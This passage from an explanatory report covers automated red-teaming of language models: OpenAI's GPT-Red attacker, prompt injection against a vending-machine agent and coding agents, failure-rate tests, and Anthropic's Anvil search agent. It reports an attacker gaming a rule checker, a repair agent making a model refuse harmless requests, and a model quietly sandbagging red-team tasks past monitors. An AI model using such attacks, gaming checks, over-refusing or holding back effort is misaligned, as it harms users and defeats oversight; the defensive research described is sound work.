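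In early experiments, OpenAI trained the attacker against a single target that learned at the same time, and the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Adding many targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, made the attacker probe each target for its particular weaknesses.

Adding more targets helps teach an attacker to probe only if the targets' weaknesses differ. Suppose there are nine targets, each with a weakness the others don't share, and the right attack for each works on it 90% of the time and on the others 5% of the time. With only one target, an attacker can succeed 90% of the time by using the same attack every time. With all nine, using the same attack succeeds only about 14% of the time on average, while an attacker that first works out which target it faces can still succeed 90% of the time. But if one attack worked 85% of the time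 on every target, an attacker would gain little from probing.

OpenAI's experience can be reconciled with Self-RedTeam, where training against a single changing target increased variety compared with training against a fixed one. OpenAI also found that attackers trained against a fixed target were more likely to collapse. Both results fit an order in which variety is lowest with a fixed target, higher with one changing target, and highest with many different targets. Self-RedTeam also starts each attack from a different request, which probably prevents some repetition regardless of the target.

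The evidence that GPT‑Red's attacks are varied is less exact. OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks found for each target on the other eight. They often failed, which shows that the attacker had adapted to its opponents. But an attacker that had only one attack for each target could produce the same result, and someone using it to test a single product would get the same attack every time. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Red's attacks also vary within a single scenario, but it bases this on reading the attacks, not on a measurement like those used for smaller attackers.

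An attacker in self-play may also learn only to counter its current targets and forget how to beat earlier ones. OpenAI tested this in a smaller experiment by setting each saved version of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the target. Later attackers did better against nearly all of them, so the attacker was keeping its old skills as it gained new ones. Attackers trained against a fixed target did well against it but worse against unfamiliar ones.

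These were all versions of one target, though, and GPT‑Red's own training partners were OpenAI models. The clearest test outside that group used an agent that Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT‑Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation of it, then achieved all three of its goals on the real one, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. This is good evidence that its skills carry over to other targets, but it is only one system, and few attackers would have such a close simulation to practise on.

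### Comparing GPT‑Red with people and with a general model

GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of attempts, against 13% for people, on scenarios from a 2025 competition in planting instructions. GPT‑Red hadn't trained on the goals and settings in those scenarios.

OpenAI ran the same test with GPT‑5.5, the general model from which it had built GPT‑Red. When GPT‑5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as people. When it could try drafts on the target and revise them, it did much better, though not as well as GPT‑Red. Repeated access to the target therefore explains part of the gap between 13% and 84%. Training also seems to contribute, since GPT‑Red succeeded more often than GPT‑5.5 with the same number of queries. GPT‑Red also tended to make more queries.

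A second comparison suggests that training matters most on harder scenarios. GPT‑Red and GPT‑5.5 each tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten scenarios that were new to GPT‑Red, carrying over what they learned from one to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT‑5.5 then stalled, while GPT‑Red solved harder ones and used fewer tokens overall. With only ten scenarios and three runs per model, the size of this difference is uncertain, but the result fits the idea that a good general model can find obvious weaknesses without special training.

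These results all concern prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make the target follow instructions it should ignore. It suits reinforcement learning because success is often easy to check. A short program can detect a secret number in a reply, for example, whereas someone has to judge whether a reply about medicine was harmful. Even so, OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit unclear rules. When one rule banned special symbols, the attacker merely asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation.

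GPT‑Red has had less training on harmful requests, long conversations and attacks hidden in images. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that GPT‑Red is weak at long conversations and image attacks, and that human testers still catch failures it misses. Its record on prompt injection is therefore weak evidence of how well the same training would uncover bad medical answers or flattery in chatbots.

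### What a failure rate of 0.05% measures

OpenAI reports a 0.05% failure rate for GPT‑5.6 Sol, but this covers only direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the user's own message. The results for GPT‑5.6 show that the rate depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT‑Red planting instructions in the competition scenarios | under 4% |
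| GPT‑Red's strongest attacks | under 23% |
| Attacks and kinds of task withheld from training | 11% to almost 50% |

The higher rates are partly due to how OpenAI chose the tests. It sorted a set of GPT‑Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT‑5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Some of the tests also contain ambiguous cases or wrong labels, so no model could get a perfect score. Still, the improvement is large by all of these measures. Over 90% of the strongest attacks had worked against an older GPT‑5 model. One kind of attack that an early version of GPT‑Red discovered worked over 95% of the time against GPT‑5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT‑5.6 Sol.

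GPT‑Red finished its training on models up to GPT‑5.5, and GPT‑5.6 then learned from its attacks. GPT‑Red could still revise an attack after seeing GPT‑5.6's replies, but its parameters no longer changed. A low failure rate against a fixed attacker shows that the target has learned to resist that attacker. The same is true of *Active Attacks*, which tested its repaired targets on prompts from attackers that had never trained against the final repaired version.

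A stricter test would be to train a new attacker against the repaired target and measure how much computing it needs to reach a given success rate. If the new attacker soon finds a fresh set of weaknesses, the repairs have mostly shifted the weaknesses rather than reduced them. But if the target fails only 0.05% of the time, the new attacker may find too few successes to learn from, and the target would then seem safer than it is. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers against stronger targets. It expects more robust models to give later attackers a better training signal, which can happen only while those attackers still succeed occasionally.

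### Searching without training an attacker

Developers now also use general models as attackers without training them for the job. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding a method that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached that goal on October 6, almost three months early. Its system, Anvil, has Claude search for weaknesses by itself.

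In tests of safeguards against biological weapons, Anvil found a more serious weakness than human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) adds that the search took no more than 48 hours. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious weakness for only one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others. In a separate test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak of a model's private reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

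A developer therefore doesn't have to train an attacker to outperform people. An agent like Anvil also avoids some of the difficulties of training. It can keep working through a long run of failures because it can read the replies and reason about what to try next. No reward pushes it towards its most successful attack, although Yu and colleagues had several untrained models write queries and found that they can be repetitive too. If the developer repairs the target, the agent can start on the new version at once.

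Anvil and GPT‑Red attacked different safeguards, so their results don't show which approach is better. OpenAI's comparison with GPT‑5.5 suggests that training still helps on hard targets and reduces the resources needed for each success. That matters most to a developer who wants to repair the target by training it on attacks, because this takes far more attacks than reporting the target's weaknesses does. For a tester who only needs to know whether a safeguard can fail, a capable agent with plenty of access to the target may be enough.

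General agents can also carry out the repairs. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave GPT‑6.1 Sol, a general model, 12 hours to restore the safety training that someone had removed from a Gemma model. On test questions that the agent hadn't used, judgements that the Gemma model had helped with a harmful request fell from 470 of 663 to 1. But judgements that it had refused a harmless request rose from 0 to 25 of 348, or about 7%, compared with 8 for Google's original model. This exceeded the limit of five percentage points that Skye and Eam had set. An automatic repairer can therefore make a target look safer by making it less useful, which OpenAI's rule about finishing the task is meant to prevent.

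Relying on a general agent also assumes that the agent is making a full effort. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Reward training should discourage this in an attacker, because a withheld attack earns no reward. If an agent without this training returns an empty report, the target could be safe, the agent could lack the skill to find a weakness, or it could have held back. A developer can partly check the agent by giving it a copy of the target with a known weakness and seeing whether it finds that weakness.
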